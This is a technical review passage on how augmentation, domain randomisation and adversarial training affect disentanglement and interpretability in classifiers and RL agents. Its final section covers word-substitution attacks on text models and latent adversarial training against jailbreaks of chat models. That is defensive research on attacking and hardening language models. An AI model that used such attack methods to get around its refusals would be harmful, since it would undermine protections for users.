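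$$\ell = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\ln\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\; y_j=y_i} e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/T}}$$

For each point, the fraction is the probability that a randomly chosen neighbour has the same label, where nearer points are more likely to be chosen. The temperature $T$ controls how much distant points count. If every point lies among others with the same label, the fraction is close to 1 and the score is close to 0.

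The result depends on what the labels stand for. Suppose a camera films a target on the left or the right (the two states), in bright light (condition A) or dim light (condition B), and one neuron represents each of the four cases as a number. In the first layout, the neuron's values for the two states are 0 and 1 in condition A, and 10 and 11 in condition B. With $T=1$ and the conditions as labels, the score is about 0, because each point's only near neighbour comes from the same condition.

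In the second layout, both conditions produce 0 and 1. A point at 0 has one neighbour from its own condition, at distance 1, and two from the other condition, at distances 0 and 1. The fraction is $e^{-1}/(1+2e^{-1}) = 0.21$, and the score is $-\ln 0.21 = 1.55$. The other three points have the same score. So the conditions are highly entangled, yet the state can be read perfectly from the neuron, which outputs 0 for left and 1 for right.

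Frosst and colleagues use whichever temperature gives the lowest score. The table shows the scores for both layouts at $T=1$ and at the lowest-scoring temperature.

| Layout | Conditions as labels, $T=1$ | States as labels, $T=1$ | Conditions as labels, best $T$ | States as labels, best $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0 and 1, B at 10 and 11 | 0.00 | 99.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| A and B both at 0 and 1 | 1.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.00 |

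The layout that entangles the conditions separates the states completely at the best temperature. So a high score across lighting conditions, like those Dai and colleagues calculated for robot agents, is not evidence that the network has entangled the factors that matter for its task.

A low score isn't evidence of disentanglement either. In the first layout, one neuron encodes both the state and the condition. Giving the condition its own neuron would disentangle them, but the score across conditions would stay at about 0.

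Mixing classes in a network's hidden layers can be useful, even when the network has to tell those classes apart. When Frosst and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the entanglement of classes in the last block first dropped sharply and then rose in every layer except the final one. They suggest that these layers learn features that several classes share. When they rewarded entanglement in the hidden layers, average accuracy rose slightly, from 89.71% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.82% to 99.16% on MNIST. Unusual inputs, including adversarial ones, also became easier to recognise because they had fewer neighbours from the predicted class than normal inputs did.

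### How augmentation separates content from style

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* that, under certain conditions, augmentation separates the factors it changes from those it leaves alone. They studied networks trained without labels to represent two versions of each image alike, while keeping the representations of different images spread out. This training rewards invariance more directly than training a classifier on augmented images does.

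They assume that a smooth, reversible process produces each image from hidden factors. The factors divide into content $c$, which augmentation never changes, and style $s$, which it may change. For an image $x$, an altered version $\tilde x$ and a network $g$, the training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde x)\rVert^2\big] - H\big(g(x)\big)$$

The first term penalises any difference between the two representations, which forces the network to ignore style because style can differ between the two inputs. The entropy $H$ rewards varied outputs, which stops the network from discarding content as well. The best network therefore satisfies $g(x) = h(c)$, where $h$ is some invertible function.

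The proof requires that every style factor has a chance of changing, that its new value can fall anywhere near the old one, and that all combinations of factors can occur. The network's output must have exactly as many dimensions as there are content factors, and training must find the best solution with unlimited data. However, the factors don't have to be independent of each other.

In simulations with five content and five style factors, the representation predicted 98% to 100% of the variation in content. It predicted only 7% of the variation in style when the factors were independent and every style factor always changed, but 80% when style depended on content. So even if a representation predicts a factor, the network doesn't necessarily encode that factor separately, because the factor may be predictable from another one.

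Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with eight output neurons on their Causal3DIdent dataset, where each image shows one of seven objects, such as a teapot or a hare, under a coloured spotlight. Some networks learned from edited images, and others from pairs of scenes rendered with different settings. The table shows how well the output predicted each factor. The scores for class appear to be accuracies, since 0.14 is the accuracy expected from guessing among seven classes.

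| What differed between the two versions | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small crops and image colours | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Hues in the scene | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
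| Positions in the scene | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.29 |

The networks mostly discarded what the augmentation changed, but they also discarded some of what it left unchanged. With small crops, they kept only the background hue, even though cropping hadn't changed the object's class. Any two crops of an image share the background colour, and the network apparently learned to match crops by this colour instead of recognising the object. When the augmentation changed the scene itself, the networks always kept the class. That is encouraging for domain randomisation, which also changes the scene, although it usually trains agents for a task rather than networks to match pairs of images.

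Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that crops and colour changes together isolate class as the only content. The table doesn't fully support this, because the output still predicted the spotlight's position with a score of 0.93. Class can't explain that score, since the dataset draws class and spotlight position independently. Perhaps the shading on an object reveals where the light is, even in a small crop.

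Inner layers also kept factors that the output had lost. When positions in the scene varied, almost none of the variation in the object's position along one axis could be predicted from the output (0.01), but most of it could be predicted from a 100-neuron layer just before the output (0.78). An analyst who finds that the output is invariant to a factor might therefore still recover that factor from an earlier layer.

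### Why the content factors can stay mixed

The theorem doesn't specify the function $h$. If the content consists of an object's shape and size, the network might encode each on its own neuron, encode their sum and difference on two neurons, or combine them in some more complicated reversible way. All of these keep the same information and ignore style equally well, so the training loss doesn't distinguish between them.

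Locatello and colleagues proved a more general impossibility result for learning from images alone. For any set of two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many reversible functions that mix every factor into every other without changing their joint distribution. For example, if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, then so are

$$\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt 2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

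An image generator that uses the first pair can produce exactly the same images as one that uses the second. A learning method trained only on the images therefore can't identify which pair the generator used, and a representation that is disentangled for one generator is entangled for the other.

A network can still learn a disentangled representation, but only if the design of the method or the structure of the data happens to favour the right factors. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods designed for disentanglement. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors.

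Labels provide some of the missing information. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue that a network trained to classify recovers the underlying features up to a linear transformation if the task depends on all of them. The features would then lie along directions that a sparse autoencoder might find, even if every neuron mixed several features and MIG was low.

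Augmentation can provide the missing information too, if its strength varies in the right way. Smith (2026), in *Variance Fingerprints*, considers an object whose horizontal and vertical positions shift at random, with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. The covariance between their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt 2$, is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2}{2}$$

If two independent factors have equal variances, their sum and difference (each divided by $\sqrt{2}$) are uncorrelated, so they look like two independent factors. But if each image has its own augmentation strength $s$, with $\sigma_1^2 = e^{s}$ and $\sigma_2^2 = e^{2s}$, the covariance of the sum and difference at $s=1$ is −2.3, which shows that they are not independent. Smith proves that, for normally distributed factors, such differences in variance are enough to identify each factor.

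Smith tested the idea on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, by randomly changing three factors, namely the shapes' horizontal position, vertical position and size. The learning method was given the strengths of these changes but not which neuron should represent which factor. Alignment is the average correlation between each factor and its matching neuron. Prediction measures how well the whole representation predicts the factors.

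| Variation in strength between images | Alignment | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

Moderate variation improved the alignment but hardly changed how much the representation revealed, so it mainly separated the factors. With the largest variation, both measures fell sharply, possibly because the shifts also became much larger.

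Ordinary augmentation is unlikely to have the same benefit. Smith designed each transformation to change one known factor and gave the learning method the strength of each transformation. The method also allowed the representation to change with the factor, whereas robust training usually rewards a network for ignoring such changes.

### Whether disentangled representations generalise better

If disentanglement itself helps a network cope with unfamiliar inputs, robustness and interpretability might support each other. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) explains why it might help. Suppose the training images include small squares and large hearts but no large squares. A model that has learned the joint probability of size and shape gives a large square a probability near zero. A model that treats the factors separately computes

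$$q(\text{large},\text{square}) = q(\text{large})\,q(\text{square}) > 0$$

and can recognise the new combination because both parts are familiar.

The evidence that disentangled representations help is mixed. *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2020) trained 1,080 models on images of a robot and found that more disentangled models tended to do better on tasks with unfamiliar inputs. This is a correlation, so some other difference between the models could explain both. Locatello and colleagues looked at a different benefit and found no sign that disentangled representations let a later model learn a task from fewer examples.

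Disentangled models can also fail on new combinations of factors. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) cites work by Montero et al. in which models scored high on disentanglement but failed when the factors interacted. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) lists several other studies that challenge the view that disentanglement is enough for this kind of generalisation.

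Separating the factors wouldn't make a network resist attacks unless the network also relied on factors that are hard to change. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features, every feature is a separate input, yet an attacker can defeat the classifier by changing them all slightly. *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness* (2023) noted a lack of studies on whether separating causes of the label from misleading correlations makes networks robust, and proposed measures for testing this.

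### The missing before-and-after comparison

Few studies seem to have measured disentanglement before and after robust training. Smith comes closest for augmentation, but compares specially designed augmentations with each other. *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (2026) found that representations change along a regular path as augmentation gets stronger, and that the change depends on the layer and the type of augmentation. It compared the overall geometry of layers, which doesn't show whether separate parts of a representation encode separate factors. Direct measurements of disentanglement appear to be even rarer for adversarial training.

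There is little reason to expect adversarial training to put each factor on its own neuron. In the toy classifier that Stevinson and colleagues analysed, rotating all the feature directions together left the best attacks unchanged, so resisting those attacks did not favour any particular rotation. Adversarial training might still change which factors a network keeps.

That possibility makes a comparison harder to interpret. If robust training made a network discard vertical position, its MIG could fall from 1 to 0.5, as in the table of codes, even though no factors had become mixed. Other methods can overstate how well a network separates factors. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) trains a small model to predict one factor, changes another factor, and measures how much worse the predictions get. A network that had discarded the second factor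 would pass this test without having separated anything.

A fair experiment would train the same classifier on images with known factors, with and without each kind of robust training. At every layer, it would measure how much information about each factor remains and how well the factors that both networks keep are separated. Artificial images would be best to start with, because some factors in natural images, such as a dog's breed and colour, are so closely linked that no network could be expected to separate them completely.

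## Control agents trained in varied environments

Dai and colleagues trained the same networks with and without one form of robust training, a kind of comparison that research on disentanglement mostly lacks. Their entanglement score indicates how invariant a layer is to the test conditions, not whether it represents different factors separately. They also examined the agents' filters, attribution maps, memory and single channels.

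### Robot arms in randomised scenes

The agents controlled two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco, and had to reach a red ball. Fetch's ball lay somewhere on a table, while Jaco's could be anywhere in a block of space beside the robot, which made Jaco's task harder. Every agent saw a small camera image, and some also received the positions, angles and velocities of the arm's joints. The only reward was 1 point for coming within 10 centimetres of the ball.

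Dai and colleagues trained 40 agents, five from different random starts for every combination of robot, input and training method. Each agent's network had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer and a memory layer, which carries information from one time step to the next. For half of the agents, the simulator changed the colours and textures of everything except the ball at every time step, but kept the physics the same.

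Randomisation usually made the agents more robust. When a red cube appeared near the ball, Jaco agents with joint input succeeded 26% of the time without randomised training and 97% of the time with it. But in dim lighting, which the training had not varied, they succeeded 59% of the time without randomised training and 44% with it. Jaco agents trained with randomisation but without joint input reached the ball only 65% of the time in the simulator's ordinary colours, although they were almost perfect in randomised ones. Dai and colleagues describe this as a kind of overfitting to the randomised visuals.

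The table gives the entanglement scores across test conditions for the first convolutional layer and the memory layer.

| Agent | First layer: ordinary | First layer: randomised | Memory layer: ordinary | Memory layer: randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, camera only | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Fetch, camera and joints | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 1.15 |
| Jaco, camera only | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
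| Jaco, camera and joints | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 1.37 |

The randomised agents had higher scores in all four layers tested. Since the score is an average of logarithms, we can convert it into a typical probability. For Jaco with joint input, the chance that a near neighbour in the memory layer came from the same condition was about 52% with ordinary training and 25% with randomisation. If the agent had completely mixed the seven conditions in the paper's plots, the chance would have been about 14%.

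Dai and colleagues conclude that randomised agents become largely invariant to irrelevant visual changes, instead of learning a different strategy for each kind of scene. But representations of altered and normal scenes can also overlap when an agent isn't robust to the change. In the plots for Jaco agents with joint input, scenes filmed by a shifted camera overlapped with normal ones, yet the shift reduced success to 36% with randomisation and 40% without. Shifting the camera changes where the ball appears in the image, so an agent that represents shifted and normal views alike will probably reach for the wrong place.

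Some of the difference in scores may also come from the agents' behaviour. An agent that fails in a reflective scene moves its arm to places a successful agent's arm never goes, so its activations could look different even if its layers ignored the reflections. The exact scores are uncertain too. Dai and colleagues calculated them after using t-SNE, which flattens activations onto a plane in a way meant to keep near neighbours together. They also report a temperature of 0, which can't be right because the formula divides by the temperature.

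### Clearer filters and heavier use of memory

Activation maximisation produced simple, colourful pictures for the first-layer channels of ordinary agents. For most randomised agents, it produced high-contrast edge detectors in the first layer. Their second-layer pictures resembled the red ball surrounded by blue-green, which a person could easily connect to the task.

Dai and colleagues also measured structure in the filters' weights, which doesn't require judging pictures by eye. Any filter is a sum of striped patterns with different widths and angles. Its spectral entropy measures how evenly its power is spread over these patterns, using the same entropy formula as the count of effective features. A filter with a single pattern has an entropy of 0, and one with random weights comes close to the maximum. Randomisation clearly lowered the entropy of first-layer filters but changed that of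 second-layer filters only slightly. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions with and without randomisation was 25 percentage points in the first layer and 4 in the second. The paper reports tiny p-values for both layers, but the test assumes that all filters are independent, even those from the same network.

It became harder to explain the agent's behavior without including the memory layer. Dai and colleagues froze the layer's state at its average value, so the agent could no longer carry information between time steps. The table gives the resulting success rates.

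| Agent | Ordinary: working memory | Ordinary: frozen memory | Randomised: working memory | Randomised: frozen memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, camera only | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.983 | 0.658 |
| Fetch, camera and joints | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.838 |
| Jaco, camera only | 0.995 | 0.919 | 0.650 | 0.422 |
| Jaco, camera and joints | 0.995 | 0.943 | 0.991 | 0.746 |

An analyst can explain most of an ordinary agent's decisions from the current image, but a randomised agent's decisions also depend on earlier images. The study doesn't establish what the agents remember. Since the colours changed at every time step, combining several views may have helped them locate the ball or the arm. Resetting the memory layer's weights to their random starting values did little harm to nearly all the agents. Even an untrained memory layer seems able to store what they need, so an analyst might not find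 much learned structure there.

Randomisation left single channels about as easy to test. Dai and colleagues expected it to create redundancy, as dropout does. They switched off each convolutional channel in turn, using the best agent from each group of five, and found no sign that randomised agents were less affected. Switching off a channel barely affected the Fetch agents, with or without randomisation, while the Jaco agents depended heavily on a few first-layer channels. In the randomised Jaco agent with joint input, the picture for one first-layer channel was almost black, which suggested a dead channel, but switching it off lowered success from 81% to 72%.

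### When attribution maps and behaviour disagree

Dai and colleagues made attribution maps by covering one patch of the image at a time. Maps for ordinary Fetch agents highlighted distracting objects near the ball, while maps for randomised agents mostly didn't. But several of the maps didn't match what the agents did, so this difference doesn't establish that the randomised agents are easier to explain.

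Among the randomised Fetch agents, the map for the agent with joint input highlighted a red cube, but the camera-only agent's map did not. Yet the cube did more harm to the camera-only agents, whose success rate fell from 98% to 91%, than to the agents with joint input, whose rate fell from almost 100% to 96%. Among the ordinary Jaco agents, the cube stood out on the camera-only agent's map and hardly appeared on the other, but both groups' success rates fell to about a quarter. The randomised Jaco agent without joint input had to find its own arm in the image to succeed, but its map showed the arm so faintly that a viewer could miss it.

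The comparison is imperfect because each map describes one image and the best agent in its group, while the success rates cover whole attempts by five agents. The maps also depend on how the experimenter covers a patch. Dai and colleagues first blurred the patches, but switched to filling each one from an average image after finding that some agents mistook the blur for the ball.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use attribution maps to explain agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and unfalsifiable. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing these by changing the game situation. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier studies typically inspected maps by eye, for a single agent in a few situations. The success rates are therefore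 stronger evidence than the maps that randomised agents ignore distractors.

### Agents that keep backgrounds apart

A second study from 2019 seems to contradict the finding about invariance. Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to balance a pole on a cart while the background colour varied from one attempt to the next. A randomised agent practised with many colours. A "regularised" agent practised only with a white background, but its loss had an extra term that penalised any difference between its representations of a state $s$ and a recoloured version $\phi(s)$:

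$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[\lVert f_\theta(s) - f_\theta(\phi(s))\rVert^2\big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network's last hidden layer. Slaoui and colleagues then used t-SNE to plot the representations of the same states with pink and green backgrounds. The randomised agent's representations formed a separate cluster for each colour, while the regularised agent's overlapped. They conclude that the randomised agent had probably learned different policies for different backgrounds. Dai and colleagues took their scores as evidence against this possibility.

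Both results can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Slaoui and colleagues also measured how much each agent's estimate of its future reward changed with the background. The standard deviation was 10.1 for an agent trained only on white backgrounds, 6.2 for the randomised agent and 3.7 for the regularised one. By this measure, randomisation made the agent less sensitive to colour than ordinary training did, as in the robot-arm study, but the agent was still more sensitive than the one trained directly for invariance.

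An entanglement score can also rise while the clusters stay separate. In the earlier single-neuron example, the two states had values of 0 and 1 in bright light and 10 and 11 in dim light, and the score across conditions was 0.00 at a temperature of 1. Moving the dim-light values to 2 and 3 raises the score to 0.38, although any value above 1.5 still means the light is dim. The score reaches 1.55 only when both conditions use the values 0 and 1. A randomised agent could fall between these extremes.

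Training details may also have mattered. The robot arms' surroundings changed colour at every time step, which makes it hard to follow a separate strategy for each colour, whereas the background behind the pole kept its colour for a whole attempt. The randomised pole-balancing agent also performed worse when the range of colours was wide, so its separate clusters may partly reflect incomplete learning.

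An agent trained only on rewards may behave differently against different backgrounds if several strategies work equally well. Slaoui and colleagues showed this with a small grid that had two equally good paths to the goal and an irrelevant number that could take two values. Randomised agents chose the same path for both values 86% of the time, and regularised agents always did. An analyst who had worked out a randomised agent's behaviour for one value could therefore be wrong about the other. The regularised agent was also consistent only within limits. In the pole-balancing task, it performed poorly against backgrounds much darker than those covered by the penalty.

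### Reading physical properties from memory

An agent benefits from representing physical properties that vary in training, unlike colours that vary. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI researchers trained a network to control a simulated hand while varying properties such as the cube's size and mass and the strength of gravity. The network never received these values, but its memory could store what it inferred from handling the cube.

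To find out what the memory contained, the researchers trained a small second network, called a probe, to predict from the memory whether a property of the cube, such as its size or mass, was above or below average. At the start of an attempt, the probe's accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. As the hand handled the cube, accuracy rose to more than 80% for size but stayed between 50% and 60% for mass. The researchers suggest that size matters more for turning the cube's faces. In support of this, another hand, which tossed a block around to turn it, stored more information about mass.

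The researchers also erased the memory partway through simulated attempts. Normally, the hand took about 5.6 seconds for its first flip of the cube and about 4 seconds once it had adapted. After the erasure, the time per flip rose sharply, then fell again as the hand relearned. So the agent used something in its memory, and the memory contained the cube's size, but neither test proves that the agent used the size. To prove that, the researchers would have to change only the part of the memory that encodes size and check whether the hand's movements changed to match.

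This randomisation gives an analyst more variables to decode from the network, because one trained to control a hand with only a single cube would not need to represent cube size.

### The diversity hypothesis

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed a more general link between varied training and interpretability. Their diversity hypothesis is that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data is diverse enough at that level. A network that sees little variety can memorise its training examples using features that may mean nothing on other data. They don't expect diversity to be sufficient in every case, because a feature must also be useful for the task.

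The idea came from an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character must avoid enemies, saws and lava to collect a coin at the end of each level. A program randomly generates each level's layout. The agent had no memory, so it chose each action from a single image. It also produced a value estimate, roughly the probability of completing the level.

Hilton and colleagues looked for features by measuring how each activation in a hidden layer contributed to the value estimate. If $a$ is the list of activations and $F$ the rest of the network, the contributions are

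$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla_a F(\alpha a)\,d\alpha\right)\odot a$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The integral averages the gradient as the activations grow from zero to their actual values, and the contributions add up to $F(a) - F(0)$. Hilton and colleagues compressed them into a few directions and looked at the image patches that activated each direction most. In the third of five convolutional layers, many directions responded to recognisable objects, such as coins or saws. These features also helped to explain the agent's mistakes. At one point the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the agent mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

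They tested this reading by editing the network. If $v$ is the direction for saws, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

removes that direction from the activations and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. After the edit, the agent lost 12.76% of levels to saws, up from 0.37%, while its losses to enemies barely changed. But the original agent lost 32.20% of levels when saws were completely invisible, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them. The feature was real, but it wasn't the whole explanation.

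To test the hypothesis, Hilton and colleagues trained two agents on each of several fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Two researchers scored eight features per agent without being told how many levels the agent had trained on. They judged whether each feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The table shows results averaged over the two agents, and feature scores averaged over the four pairings of agent and researcher.

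| Training levels | New levels completed (%) | Features judged interpretable (%) | Range of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 20 | 3.8–52.5 |
| 300 | 67 | 13 | 6.3–22.5 |
| 1,000 | 74 | 14 | 10.0–21.3 |
| 3,000 | 90 | 35 | 23.8–45.0 |
| 10,000 | 97 | 68 | 53.8–90.0 |
| 30,000 | 99 | 85 | 75.0–90.0 |
| 100,000 | 99 | 84 | 70.0–96.3 |

The overall trend is strong, but interpretability didn't improve between 100 and 1,000 levels, even though the agents got better at new levels. The judgements were also noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%.

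Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, because memorisation produces a smoother value estimate. They also stopped scoring when they thought the trend was clear, which could have biased the result. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

The scoring rule is also a problem because it counted against a feature if irrelevant background objects affected the value estimate. An agent that has memorised its levels may use those objects to recognise where it is, and an analyst who discovers this has understood the agent correctly, even though the cues are poor ones. The experiment therefore partly measures whether an agent uses sensible cues, as well as whether people can tell which cues it uses.

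Training on more levels with random layouts doesn't determine how a network weighs cues that always appear together. In CoinRun, every level ends with a coin and long walls. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the walls, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the walls, with much the same effect. In the second case, an attribution map would show the walls lowering the value estimate.

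The results for small visual details also didn't fit the hypothesis well. Feature visualisation produced only clouds of colour beyond the first layer, and Hilton and colleagues suspected that the game contained too few visual patterns. They generated new artwork for the objects, added noise to the images and briefly tried adversarial training, but the visualisations didn't noticeably improve. They think an agent could still solve the altered game with simple shortcuts, such as detecting small groups of pixels, and suggest that diversity may have to be judged by what the task requires.

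Most robust training is closer to adding noise or new artwork than to adding levels. A new layout changes the correct actions, whereas noise is meant to leave them unchanged. The CoinRun results are stronger evidence that varying a task's structure makes representations easier to interpret than that varying its appearance does. The clearer filters in the robot-arm study suggest that varying appearance can help too, perhaps when it makes a shortcut unreliable.

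Direct follow-up tests are hard to find. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) supports the argument about memorisation. Agents that always played the levels in the same order became competent at the first several, but did very badly when the order was random. The study didn't examine the agents' features. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandey, 2025) applied attribution methods to agents in procedurally generated games, but compared five kinds of agent, not different amounts of training diversity.

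### Adversarially trained agents

For image classifiers, adversarial training often gives clearer and more faithful gradients. There is less evidence for agents, and it is less favourable. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) compared ordinary and adversarially trained agents on four Atari games. The adversarial method adds a penalty whenever a small change to the image could make another action look better than the agent's current choice.

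For each image $i$ in a run of the game, Korkmaz calculated the gradient $g_i$, the direction in which a small change would most quickly undermine the agent's choice. The matrix

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^\top$$

combines the gradients from all $n$ images. Its main eigenvector is the single direction that best matches them, and it has one entry per pixel, so it can serve as a map of where the agent is sensitive throughout the game. In the adversarially trained agents, this map was concentrated on small, separate areas, which were not the areas that mattered most for ordinary agents. In two of the three games with results over time, the size of the gradient also varied much more from image to image.

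Korkmaz concludes that adversarially trained agents still rely on non-robust features, but the maps alone can't establish this. The matrix behind each map has a main eigenvector unless all the gradients are zero, and Korkmaz scales that eigenvector to length 1, so an agent a thousand times less sensitive would get an equally vivid map. A sensitive area may also be one that the agent should watch. In Pong, the ordinary agent's map highlighted the strip where its paddle moves, which any good player has to follow.

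The uneven gradients are a more practical concern. If an agent is very sensitive at only a few moments in a game, an analyst who checks a handful of images could miss them. But Korkmaz plotted standardised gradients, which show relative jumps and not whether the adversarially trained agents were more sensitive overall.

Korkmaz's earlier paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) reports that adversarially trained agents share directions of high sensitivity with ordinary ones. This is hard to reconcile with the later finding that the sensitive areas had moved. Korkmaz also cites another of their earlier papers, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), for evidence that adversarially trained agents are more vulnerable than ordinary ones to natural changes such as blur, rotation and altered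 brightness. We therefore can't assume that an agent trained against attacks has learned to see the game as people do.

Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, approached the question from the other side, by training for clear maps and then testing robustness. They started with a trained agent and drew maps by blurring one patch of the image at a time. They then trained a new agent to act like the first while keeping its gradient small wherever blurring had made little difference:

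$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[M^{\text{blur}}_i \le 0.1\big]\,M^{\text{grad}}_i\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{new}})\big]$$

The first term averages the new agent's gradient map $M^{\text{grad}}$ over the pixels that scored 0.1 or less on the old agent's blur map, and the second penalises differences between the two agents' choices.

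In one task, a red agent had to fetch a green object in a small room. Xing and colleagues counted the agent and the green object as important and empty floor as unimportant. An important pixel ranked above an unimportant one with probability 0.840 in the old agent's gradient map and 0.997 in the new agent's. The new agent also withstood four kinds of attack much better, both in this task and in simulated driving. Copying the old agent without the gradient penalty made only a small difference.

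This supports the view that clear gradients and resistance to attack go together in agents too, but it doesn't show that the new agent used better cues. The old agent's blur map already scored 0.989, which suggests that the old agent was relying on the right objects and only its gradient was noisy. In the earlier two-pixel example, training likewise cleaned up the gradient without changing the output on any real image. Clear gradients are still useful in practice because they make a fast map usable. In the driving task, a gradient map took 0.002 seconds to calculate, while a blur map took almost a second, far too slow for a moving car.

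### Newer methods that could test the link

Recent studies of agents have gone beyond maps and lists of features. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a network plans its moves in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and criticises earlier work on games for finding concepts without analysing the algorithm that uses them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers directly changed a game-playing agent's internal plan. For example, they added the agent's representation of "never" to squares along the shortest route to make it solve the level by a longer one. The resulting change in behaviour was consistent with the agent using these representations to plan.

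Both studies explain how a trained agent works, but neither compares training methods. Researchers could make such edits to agents trained on a few levels and to agents trained on many, then count how often each agent follows the altered plan. That would test whether an analyst understands the agent well enough to predict and control it, without anyone judging whether a feature looks sensible.

Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to robot models. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) uses one with 2,048 features to look for signs of success and failure across 500 task attempts in a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to compare families of robot models. It describes each feature with several statistics, including the share of attempts in which the feature appears.

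That last statistic would suit a new test of the diversity hypothesis. A feature that helps an agent recognise one memorised level should appear in few attempts, while a detector for saws should appear in many. If training on more levels produced features that appear in more attempts, this would support the part of the hypothesis about memorisation, but people would still have to check whether those features were understandable.

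## Language models trained against attacks

The classifiers and agents discussed so far take images as input, and an attacker can change a pixel by any small amount. Attacks on text usually swap words for synonyms instead, because a word can't be changed slightly. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, calculate that a text of $N$ words with $M$ substitutes for each word has $(M+1)^N-1$ altered versions. A 20-word sentence with five synonyms per word has about 3.7 quadrillion, so attack programs can search only a tiny fraction of the versions. A swap can also change what the sentence means, and then the classifier's new answer may be right.

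A training program can avoid this search by changing numbers instead of words. A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the program can change these numbers in a harmful direction, as it would change pixels. Latent adversarial training does the same to the activations of a later layer. But a perturbed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word, so people can't inspect it the way they could look at an altered photograph and judge whether it looked like a crab.

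The behaviour that training protects is often different too. A chat model should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so it has to represent whether a request is harmful. Robust training should make it ignore the way a request is disguised without making it ignore the harm. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a version of latent adversarial training with this aim. Each training example pairs a request $x$ with a harmless reply $y$ and a harmful reply $\tilde y$:

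$$\min_\theta \max_{\delta}\; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big) - L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ computes the activations that the attack perturbs, and $g_\theta$ is the rest of the model. The attack makes the harmful reply more likely and the harmless one less likely, and training counters both effects.

### Early claims about text classifiers

Yoo and Qi reported that adversarial training could make text classifiers more interpretable as well as more robust. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to label reviews as positive or negative. During adversarial training, they added altered texts equal to 20% of the training set in every pass through the data.

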